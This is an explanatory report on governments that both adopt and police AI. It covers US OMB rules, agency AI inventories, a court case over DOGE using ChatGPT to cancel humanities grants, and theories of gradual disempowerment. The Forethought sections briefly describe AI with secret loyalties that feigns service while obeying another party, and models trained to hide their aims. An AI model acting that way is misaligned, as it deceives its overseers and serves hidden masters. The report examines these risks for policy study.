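# Governments as both users of AI and monitors of its use

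## What is the conflict when a government both uses AI and oversees its use?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for their own administrative work, from chatbots that draft letters to programs that score applications, and they also make rules on AI. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is responsible for both across the whole federal administration. It sets rules for how federal agencies use AI and has to speed up that use, while also writing the safeguards and collecting the agencies' reports on them.

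Under the Biden administration, OMB's memorandum M-24-10 already covered both innovation and risk management in agencies' use of AI. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced it with the current rules, memorandum M-25-21, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB ordered agencies to drop "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold AI back and to publish strategies that make adoption a priority. It also set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies send OMB a yearly inventory of their AI uses and must tell it within 30 days when they exempt a high-impact system from a safeguard. OMB also convenes and chairs a council of the agencies'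 chief AI officers.

The administration treats using AI and overseeing its use as one task. In the announcement by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the slow spread of AI in agencies and promised that the new policies would raise both public trust and efficiency. OMB described good governance as "an enabler of effective and safe innovation". This makes some sense, because officials and citizens avoid tools they distrust, and an office that knows how agencies work can write safeguards that agencies can follow.

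OMB repeated the arrangement inside each agency, which must name a chief AI officer to "champion" its AI goals. The same officer maintains the inventory, tracks the high-impact uses, oversees compliance with the safeguards and may waive a safeguard for a particular system after a written risk assessment.

### Delegation, influence and gradual disempowerment

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work that people used to do, or shape decisions they used to make, even if a person still signs off on the result. An official who signs a letter written by a chatbot, for example, has delegated the writing. Most delegation is routine. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, lists the common cases in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*: researching a question, summarising documents, preparing a first draft, transcribing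 a meeting and revising a text.

Delegation in this sense covers far more than OMB's high-impact category, which calls for closer risk management. In August 2026, for example, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memo to encourage AI in federal recruitment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Even if OPM is right, an agency that uses such a tool has handed part of the work of judging applicants to software.

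Human influence is people's ability to change what an institution does, by voting, working in it, refusing, suing, paying or protesting. Delegating work to AI does not always reduce this influence. Software that transcribes a hearing does not change the claimant's rights, and software that translates it may help her argue her case. Software that replaces officials who could have refused an unlawful instruction removes one way people restrain a state. Counting AI systems does not distinguish between these cases.

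Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. Its fullest statement is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes explicit influence, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. An economy needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. The paper argues that if AI becomes more competitive than people in nearly all these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and those who resist the change lose out to those who do not. This could happen even if nobody intends it and every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. The argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, and it depends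 on AI becoming good enough to replace people across most of society. The paper offers no measurement showing that the process is under way.

### Using, regulating and watching

A state can use AI in its own offices, regulate the companies that make it, and monitor how much work society and the state itself have delegated to it.

Use and regulation are easy to tell apart. OMB distinguishes them in its memorandum, which covers AI that agencies develop, buy or use but expressly excludes their regulation of AI outside government. A tax office that buys a chatbot is using AI, while a ministry that requires chatbot makers to test their products is regulating others.

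A government needs different information to monitor AI than to use it. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For culture, they would compare how much widely read or viewed material comes from people and from machines. Their political measures include the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and the security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand their own laws. They acknowledge that some basic questions remain open, including how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. They don't say which institution should do the measuring.

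No institution has clearly taken on the job of monitoring AI use. A statistical office could collect some of the economic figures with little conflict, since it would be observing firms and households. The conflict is greater when the state monitors its own delegation to AI, because the people with the best access to the facts are running the programmes. The closest US tool is the inventory in which each agency lists its own AI uses. It gives outsiders some information, but the Office of Management and Budget designed it to record uses, so it does not show how much of a decision officials have handed over to AI.

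A body has a dual role when it promotes or uses a technology and is also responsible for overseeing it. Suppose an agency has told its chief AI officer to roll out a tool for sorting applications. The same officer runs the process that decides whether the tool is high-impact, which would require testing, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. The officer's duty to adopt the tool conflicts with the duty to classify it. This conflict exists before the officer makes any decision and doesn't imply bad faith, just as a judge has a conflict of interest when his brother is a party to the case.

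A monitor here is a body that observes and reports on delegation to AI. In self-monitoring, the body that uses an AI system also classifies, tests and reports on it. A monitor is independent if the agencies it observes do not control its budget, staff or access. Officials use the word "independent" more loosely. OMB, for example, requires an independent reviewer for the impact assessment of each high-impact use, and defines this reviewer as someone within the agency who took no part in developing the system. The reviewer is independent of the project, but the agency still pays their salary, so this is self-monitoring.

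The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given its chief AI officer wider power to grant exemptions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised directive that lets the officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult other officials, write down the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office independently reviews these waivers. The same officer also approves AI uses and can order them retired.

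### The American institutions

Five American institutions and procedures come up repeatedly in this subject, and readers elsewhere may not know them.

- OMB prepares the president's budget and directs the management of the executive branch. Agencies depend on it for their funding requests, which gives its memoranda weight beyond their legal force.
- The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was the cost-cutting initiative that the Trump administration set up in 2025. Its stated aim, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) quotes it, was to "use modern technology" against "waste, fraud, and abuse". The AI that DOGE deployed does not appear in the agencies' inventories.
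- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the auditor that works for Congress, outside the president's chain of command. It publishes findings and recommendations but cannot order an agency to follow them.
- An inspector general is a watchdog office inside a federal agency that audits and investigates that agency. It reports to the agency's head and to Congress, and the president can dismiss most of the people who hold the post.
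- Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone who sends them and must answer the significant ones before the rule becomes final. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency skipped these steps.

GAO already follows federal AI use closely. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicted in November 2026 that this use would slow over the next eight to ten months because the trial periods and discounts agencies had relied on were running out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

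### Who holds which role in the US, the UK and the EU

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to a legal summary in Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, for now the new term covers the same systems as the old one, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. The AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, is therefore now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

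| Place | Promotes or builds AI for government | Tests or regulates companies' AI | Watches the state's own delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, late 2026 | OMB, with a chief AI officer in each agency | NIST's centre CAISSI, through voluntary agreements | Agencies report on themselves to OMB |
| United Kingdom, as arranged in 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, through its Government Digital Service | AI Security Institute, in the same department, which tests models but does not regulate | Departments publish records on their own tools, to a standard that the Government Digital Service maintains |
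| European Union, as arranged in 2024 | European Commission, for its own administration | AI Office, inside the Commission | European Data Protection Supervisor, for the AI systems of EU institutions |

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's work on commercial AI systems. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The description does not cover how much work federal agencies have handed to those same systems.

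NIST also promotes AI innovation. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation, and took on two of the programme's efforts (NIST, 2026). On its general AI page, NIST places the government at the forefront of both "evaluating frontier models and promoting American SI innovation".

CAISSI's independence from the White House has also become uncertain. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), published on 8 November, cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the claim rests on those two sources. The centre had no permanent head at the time, and its allocation of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British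 counterpart's budget. Some critics feared political control over its findings, while other observers thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The Associated Press also wrote that CAISSI had stopped publishing research. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so by then it was publishing at least some technical work again.

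In October 2026, Trump placed a new coordinating team, the Super Intelligence Force, above these offices. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders: the director of national intelligence; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law against companies; and the director of OPM, which had urged other agencies a few weeks earlier to use AI in hiring. They report to the president and his chief of staff. This team, too, is responsible for both promotion and protection, since it must keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting the interests of Americans.

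In Britain, one department has both roles. In January 2025 the government moved its central digital teams into an enlarged Government Digital Service within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. These teams include the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for civil servants. The department also contains the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' most capable models. The department's ministers therefore answer for both the digital teams and the institute, although the two do different work.

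The European Commission also both uses and regulates AI. It adopted a strategy for using AI in its own administration in January 2024, and it houses the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. However, the Act assigns supervision of the AI systems that EU institutions use to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is independent of the Commission. The Supervisor checks whether particular systems comply with the law, a narrower task than tracking how much of the institutions' work has moved to AI.

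## Does handing administration to AI weaken people's influence over the state?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode the implicit influence that people have over a state because it needs them. They argue that people could then keep every formal right, including the vote, and still lose most of their say.

### Why governments have needed their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's thesis that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. Governments had a reason to build schools if they wanted productive workers, and to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Kulveit and colleagues think the same reliance shaped autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later.

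History supports this part of the argument, but the evidence is limited because many other things changed over the same centuries. South Korea and Taiwan show the order of events, but not that the need for educated citizens caused the change.

The state's need for people also gives them leverage from day to day. Tax offices depend on most people paying without resistance. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a totalitarian government needs people to run its security services, and a government that mistreats the people it recruits from risks its own forces overthrowing it or standing aside while others do.

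Kulveit and colleagues come closest to a test with the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income. Its citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This example supports only the claim about taxes. An oil state still employs human clerks and police, so it doesn't show what happens when a government can do without them too.

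The rest of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is conjecture, and they present it as what could or might happen. Earlier machines mostly helped officials work faster, but AI could replace officials in many functions while making the state more capable. If AI systems did much of the work in the economy, the state could live on taxes from their profits and would have less reason to invest in people. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. AI could also draft and interpret laws until ordinary people needed AI to understand them.

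Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why governments would hand administration to AI. States compete with each other, software costs less than administrators in the long run, and AI systems don't take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Governments already cite the first two reasons openly. It is uncertain whether these pressures would lead a state to continue over its citizens' objections. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would correct another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state more than it depended on them.

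The predicted change in taxation has not visibly begun. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A government that replaces a ministry's clerks with software still depends on its citizens' taxes and still recruits soldiers, but it immediately loses the clerks' ability to question, delay or refuse an instruction. Current AI programmes in administration are therefore relevant mainly to the part of the argument about officials.

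When software replaces an official's judgement, the official's influence can pass to elected leaders, to the companies that supply the models, or to no one.

### Influence that passes to leaders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Forethought, an organisation that researches advanced AI, describes how leaders could gain from replacing officials with AI. Even dictators rely on many other people, which spreads power because those people can carry out an order half-heartedly, refuse it or report it to outsiders. A leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal only to him no longer has to persuade anybody.

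Forethought also considers "backsliding", in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power from within the system, without needing soldiers. Governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them, including selectively against opponents. Forethought worries most about replacing people with AI in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

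Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because it thinks there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But leaders have real authority, so a system that follows the president sounds reasonable, and it isn't obvious what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a popular president orders the executive branch to use AI that puts his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems available then.

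US agencies have so far documented much milder uses of AI. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, suggested at a conference that AI could read executive orders and OMB memos to help keep agencies' work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Three units of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had already reported AI tools for compliance with executive orders or other administration policies.

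One of those units, the Administration for Children and Families, runs two such tools, which flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* found both listed as deployed, with the stated aims of making review efficient and reducing the burden on staff.

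Every president tries to make agencies carry out his orders, and flagging a document does not itself cancel a grant, but using an AI tool to do the flagging changes who interprets the order. If programme officers read the files themselves, some would interpret the order broadly and others narrowly, whereas a single tool applies the same interpretation everywhere. The public record doesn't settle how much this matters in practice. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticises the typically one-sentence inventory descriptions and the general lack of public consultation. Such entries don't show how many flagged grants lost their funding or how often officials overruled the tool.

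A remedy for this kind of shift must specify whose instructions government AI follows. Forethought recommends that it follow the law and serve no partisan interest, and that suppliers write these limits into their contracts, which a government cannot rewrite alone. It also recommends outside audits and more technical expertise in the legislature. A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing them would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, and that some leaders seize power only when they have an easy chance.

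### Influence that passes to suppliers

An agency that uses a commercial model also depends on the company that trained it. Forethought's extreme case is a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the institution but works for someone else, most likely an executive of the AI company. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build this into a prominent system undetected. It expects this to become easier once AI does most of a company's development work and few employees remain who might notice. The evidence so far consists of demonstrations in which researchers trained models to hide their aims.

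Suppliers can also gain influence without planning to. A model's training affects how it interprets vague words and which requests it refuses, and officials who rely on its answers adopt those choices. At HHS, the data company Palantir is the listed vendor for both of the DEI tools and for more than 15 entries in the department's inventory, most of them in the same unit. This shows that one unit relies heavily on one supplier, but not that Palantir influenced any decision.

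Rules about whose orders an AI system follows don't help if nobody can tell whom it actually obeys. Forethought therefore proposes that outsiders audit models' internal workings and training data, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent companies. Rules that protect citizens from a leader can also conflict with the aim of limiting companies' power, because a contract under which a company's model refuses certain government orders gives the company a veto over elected officials.

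### Influence that passes to nobody

Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned that people could lose influence over the state without anyone gaining it. In their scenario, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Each answer may be sound, but after some years high-level decisions lose their connection to citizens "and even politicians". People still vote and ministers still sign decisions, but officials who want to review a decision may need further AI systems to understand it. In the extreme version, the state acts to preserve itself and treats human judgement as a source of error.

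Voting out a leader or changing supplier would not reverse this. An audit might not find a fault either, because every system could be doing what its owner asked. The remedy has to change how the work is arranged. A government could reserve some decisions for people who understand them and can say no, and keep enough trained staff to do the work without the software. It would also have to measure the drift, and a later section covers the paper's proposals for doing so. All this takes money and slows the work, which a government that fears its rivals may not want to accept. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

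### Do elections and courts still bind the state?

Voters can remove a government that delegates its work to AI, and judges can strike down what it did with AI's help. A judge has already done so in a case involving the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars and museums.

The law gives outsiders a part in decisions at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). After expert panels and staff assess applications, a council made up of private citizens and the chairperson reviews them, and the chairperson normally has to wait for the council's advice before deciding. The agency's acting chairman testified that chairs had accepted that advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

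In early April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that DOGE staff first searched short project summaries for words such as "tribal" and "immigrants", then turned to ChatGPT. They asked it whether each project related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and wanted a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. They never told it what they meant by DEI, and they rejected none of its classifications. A project on veterans kept its grant, while one on Chinese-American veterans lost it. DOGE itself put the signature of NEH's then acting chairman on the termination letters.

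The scholars' associations and individual grantees sued. In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that using it was no excuse (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also upheld an order to restore research grants that the government had cut for their connection to DEI.

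This case is good evidence that courts can hold people responsible for what they do with AI. The software even helped the plaintiffs, because a written prompt leaves a clearer record than a conversation between two officials, and McMahon could see the prompt used to sort the grants.

The ruling also had limits. It came 13 months after the cuts, and it made the government withdraw the letters but did not order immediate payment. By then, the grant periods of at least three of the individual plaintiffs had run out. Large associations brought one of the suits, including the historians' association, which has more than 10,400 members. A person who loses a benefit without learning that software had flagged her file would have a harder time challenging the decision. The case also cannot settle the dispute over gradual disempowerment, because people made the decision throughout. Two DOGE employees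 took over a choice that Congress had given to the chairperson, with a council to advise.

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues fits one part of the decision better. The DOGE employees chose the question, but nobody chose the definition of DEI used to decide the individual grants, so no person gained influence over that part.

### Is an official's discretion the people's influence?

Officials are unelected, so when one delays an elected government's instructions because she dislikes them, the public loses influence. Discretion also leaves room for favouritism and prejudice. On this view, the tools at HHS serve democracy because voters chose the president, his orders are public, and the software applies them to everyone in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a highly automated state might have less petty corruption and more efficient services.

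This reply works well for lawful orders but badly for unlawful ones. Forethought is concerned with officials who refuse orders that are illegal or plainly wrong, and society wants that refusal whichever party holds office. The president and Congress, both elected, also sometimes want different things. McMahon noted that Congress had not authorised NEH to revoke grants wholesale because a new administration disagreed with the old one. A tool that checks grants against executive orders enforces the president's wishes, so somebody still has to be able to check whether the result respects the statute. A system that refused unlawful orders as reliably as a good official does would meet most of this objection.

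Presidents can also limit officials' discretion without AI. An executive order in the Federal Register directs agency heads to seek to move career posts that influence policy into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders the government can dismiss more easily. If officials become more compliant, this order and the staff cuts of 2025, which a later section covers, will make it harder to tell whether AI is the cause.

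### Can better service strengthen citizens?

People get little use from a right if the office that enforces it takes years to reply, so some of the health department's AI projects could increase people's influence. Its Office for Civil Rights has tried using ChatGPT to explain legal concepts in plain language and find patterns in court rulings on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Another unit plans an AI agent to help answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records. If the agent helped release documents sooner, citizens and journalists could check the government more easily.

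These benefits remain possibilities. The civil rights tools were pilots and the records agent was not yet in use when FedScoop described them, and FedScoop mentions no results for the public. The civil rights office said it was running its pilots because it was short of staff. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that AI can make government better but cannot replace all human decision-making, especially during rapid downsizing.

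Kulveit and colleagues would accept that service might improve and still worry, because people can receive good service from a state that they cannot influence. Better service also gives people influence when it helps them contest what the government does. A faster reply to a records request helps in this way, but a faster refusal of a grant helps only if the applicant can find out why and appeal.

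### Is concentrated power the likelier danger?

The most direct criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post that its author calls "very rough". It accepts much of the argument, including that states will lose an incentive to look after their citizens once those citizens' labour has no value. But it argues that this would concentrate power in the hands of a few capital owners, executives and officials, and would disempower everyone only if the AI systems themselves were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims other than the ones people wanted.

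The author argues that some dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. These people could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they have strong reasons to keep control. The author therefore guesses, without a calculation, that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

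The post also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. It suggests that many problems of oversight could be solved if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. This would work only if those systems were trustworthy and available to everyone, and the post acknowledges that society might not choose to provide them.

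Finally, the author thinks people can wait before responding. A coup may be too far along to stop by the time it becomes visible, while a gradual process leaves time to study it and respond with better tools. But waiting makes sense only if someone is watching and people keep enough leverage to act on what they learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same process to weaken that leverage, because gains in economic power bring political power. The author later makes the strongest version of their case and finds it more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete, and users come to prefer AI that flatters them over AI that tells the truth.

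In both accounts, most people could lose influence over the state. The accounts differ on whether anyone would keep it. Limits on leaders and companies would be the right response if a few people kept control, but they would not be enough if those few lost control too.

### What evidence would tell the views apart?

Governments already hold some useful evidence. An agency that uses tools to check grants against executive orders could publish how many grants the tools flagged, how many of those an official cleared and what happened to the rest. The figures would show that officials still exercise judgement if they regularly overruled the tools. If nobody ever did, as in the NEH case, the flags would in effect be final.

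Testers could also give a government AI system a range of unlawful instructions, some of them disguised, and compare how often it refuses with how often human officials have refused such instructions. If the system refused at least as often, that would weaken Forethought's concern and support those who think replacing officials with AI would not harm democracy. Forethought wants several independent groups to run such tests.

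An agency could test for suppliers' influence by running the same files through models from several companies with identical instructions. If the results differed widely, the outcomes of cases would depend on which company the agency chose. The agency could run this test at little cost, without suspecting bad faith or having access to a company's secrets.

Testing whether automated administration weakens people's influence over the state requires comparisons over years. Researchers could look at countries with similar elections and ask whether governments that automate more of their administration respond less to complaints, public consultations and court rulings. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because governments that dislike constraint may automate more eagerly. To test the claim that states only invest in people whose taxes they need, researchers could track labour's share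 of national income and spending on schools. If labour's share fell for a decade while elected governments kept up school spending, that claim would look weaker.

The best way to tell whether power has become concentrated or influence has passed to nobody would be to watch a government try to take a function back from AI when the systems work as specified and no company obstructs it. If the government succeeds, its leaders still hold the power. If it fails because no remaining staff know the work, or because rivals would gain too much, that would support the distinctive claim of Kulveit and colleagues. The post's author objects that the paper never explains concretely how leaders could end up in that position.

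## How much AI do governments use, and what do they report about it?

Researchers need a record of what a state has handed to AI before they can test whether automation weakens people's influence over it. The main US record is the federal agencies' yearly AI use case inventory. President Trump ordered it in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). OMB tells agencies what to list and combines their lists into one file.

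### The 2025 inventory

Agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025. OMB defines a use as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI for its work, so one product can appear in several entries, and one entry can cover thousands of staff. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the inventory from OMB's data file, counts 1,040 uses in operation, 440 in pilots, 1,479 in development or procurement and 314 retired. The remaining 338 fall under none of these stages. Agencies were therefore running about 29% of the uses they listed, or 41% including pilots.

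Five agencies accounted for more than half of the reported AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 447 for HHS, 425 for NASA, 367 for Veterans Affairs, 340 for Energy and 314 for Justice. Many of the tools do office work, such as summarising text, but others affect the public directly. Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's 33 uses support services and benefits processing, while 170 uses at Justice and 86 at Homeland Security support law enforcement.

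Contractors build much of this AI. Most entries don't state who developed the tool, but of the 1,600 or so that do, contractors worked on about 63 per cent, alone or with agency staff. Among tools in full operation, the share was 72 per cent. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build prototypes but need suppliers to put them into service, or that newer projects may rely more on the agencies' own staff, but the inventory doesn't show which explanation is right.

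An agency may not have the code, model or training data of an AI product it bought, which can make oversight harder. OMB allows such an agency to test the product by sending it queries and observing the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and collecting the results. In the second case, the agency depends on the supplier for evidence about the supplier's own product. The problem predates the current rules. Gizmodo's *Federal agencies lack critical information about some of their riskiest AI systems* reported that commercial suppliers alone had developed more than half of the riskiest systems in the 2024 inventory.

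### Why the growth figures differ

Government Executive reported that the US federal inventory of AI uses grew by 105 per cent in 2025, while Brookings reported 69 per cent. Both used the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after agencies' submissions were due, and OMB said it would add updates as they arrived. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) gives a later 2024 total of 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

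The later total is the better baseline. OMB's December list omits the Justice Department, for example, which Brookings counts among the five agencies that reported the most AI uses for 2024. The 105 per cent figure therefore comes from comparing a nearly complete year with an incomplete one.

Even 69 per cent overstates how much faster agencies took up AI, because NASA went from 18 entries to 425. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its strategy or its use of AI, but had started to list research and development uses that it had left out before. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy had told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance clarified what counted as research. For 2025, OMB told agencies to include research meant to develop particular AI applications for their own use.

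| Comparison | Uses in 2024 | Uses in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OMB's first count, December 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| From the later, fuller count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Fuller count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Fuller count, without NASA and Energy | about 2,050 | 2,846 | about 40% |

The last row is a cautious estimate because some of Energy's increase may be real. Growth of 40 to 50 per cent in a year is still fast.

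Another rule lowers the total. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code, so an agency can enter each use once even if many offices do it. OMB's Eric Ueland said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Giving all those people a drafting tool may add nothing to the main count, while a small research project adds one, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much work agencies have delegated to AI.

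The number of agencies varies too. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted, while Brookings and AI Analytics count 41 that reported uses. They don't explain the difference, but OMB's instructions may explain it. An agency without AI must still notify OMB and post a notice, and another may have only common commercial uses to certify. The US International Trade Commission's *2024 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2024), from the year before, states that the agency reviewed its work and found no uses it had to list.

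### What the inventory leaves out

The largest gap in the inventories is defence. The Department of Defense doesn't have to inventory its individual uses of AI, and the intelligence agencies are also exempt. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so an agency could automate a benefits decision with a fixed formula and the inventory would not record it.

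The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, but it must still follow the safeguards for high-impact AI outside national security systems. Outsiders therefore have no list against which to check its compliance. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both requirements.

DOGE's AI is missing too, as Brookings notes. The clearest public account of it comes from the lawsuit over the humanities grants.

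Agencies can withhold further entries from the public if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy. OMB forbids withholding entries to hide inefficiency, violations of law or embarrassing mistakes, but each agency applies this rule to itself. AI Analytics found 24 withheld entries, 15 of them at NASA, a small number compared with the 3,611.

### What makes a use high-impact

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 applies safeguards only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on civil rights, liberties or privacy; access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information.

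OMB also lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes are high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, predicting crime, identifying suspects by their faces, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who apply to enter the country, detecting benefit fraud, and hiring or dismissing federal employees. An agency can still decide that a particular use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition.

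Seven safeguards apply to a use that keeps the label:

- The agency tests the system before deployment and plans how to reduce its risks.
- It completes an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from inside the agency comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
- It monitors the system for harm and for changes in performance.
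- It trains the people who operate the system.
- It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- It gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- It offers users and the public a way to comment, again where appropriate.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put these safeguards in place. An agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People who interact with a pilot should be able to opt out "when possible".

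### Who classifies a use and who can waive a safeguard

Agency officials make these decisions themselves. An official who concludes that a use in one of the presumed categories isn't high-impact must document the finding and notify the chief AI officer. That officer can reopen the question at any time and must give the determination to OMB on request.

OMB wants officials to assess and accept risks at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose people responsible for the results of the programme using the AI. These people know the work best and will have to explain any failure, but they also rely on the AI to meet their targets, which gives them a reason to underestimate its risks.

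Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and the officer cannot delegate this power. To grant a waiver, the officer must find that following the safeguard for the specific system would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, and of each determination that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, with the reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

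In principle, outsiders can see both kinds of exemption. But if officials never placed a use in a presumed category, outsiders see it only as an ordinary entry in the inventory.

### How "principal basis" can exclude a tool that advises

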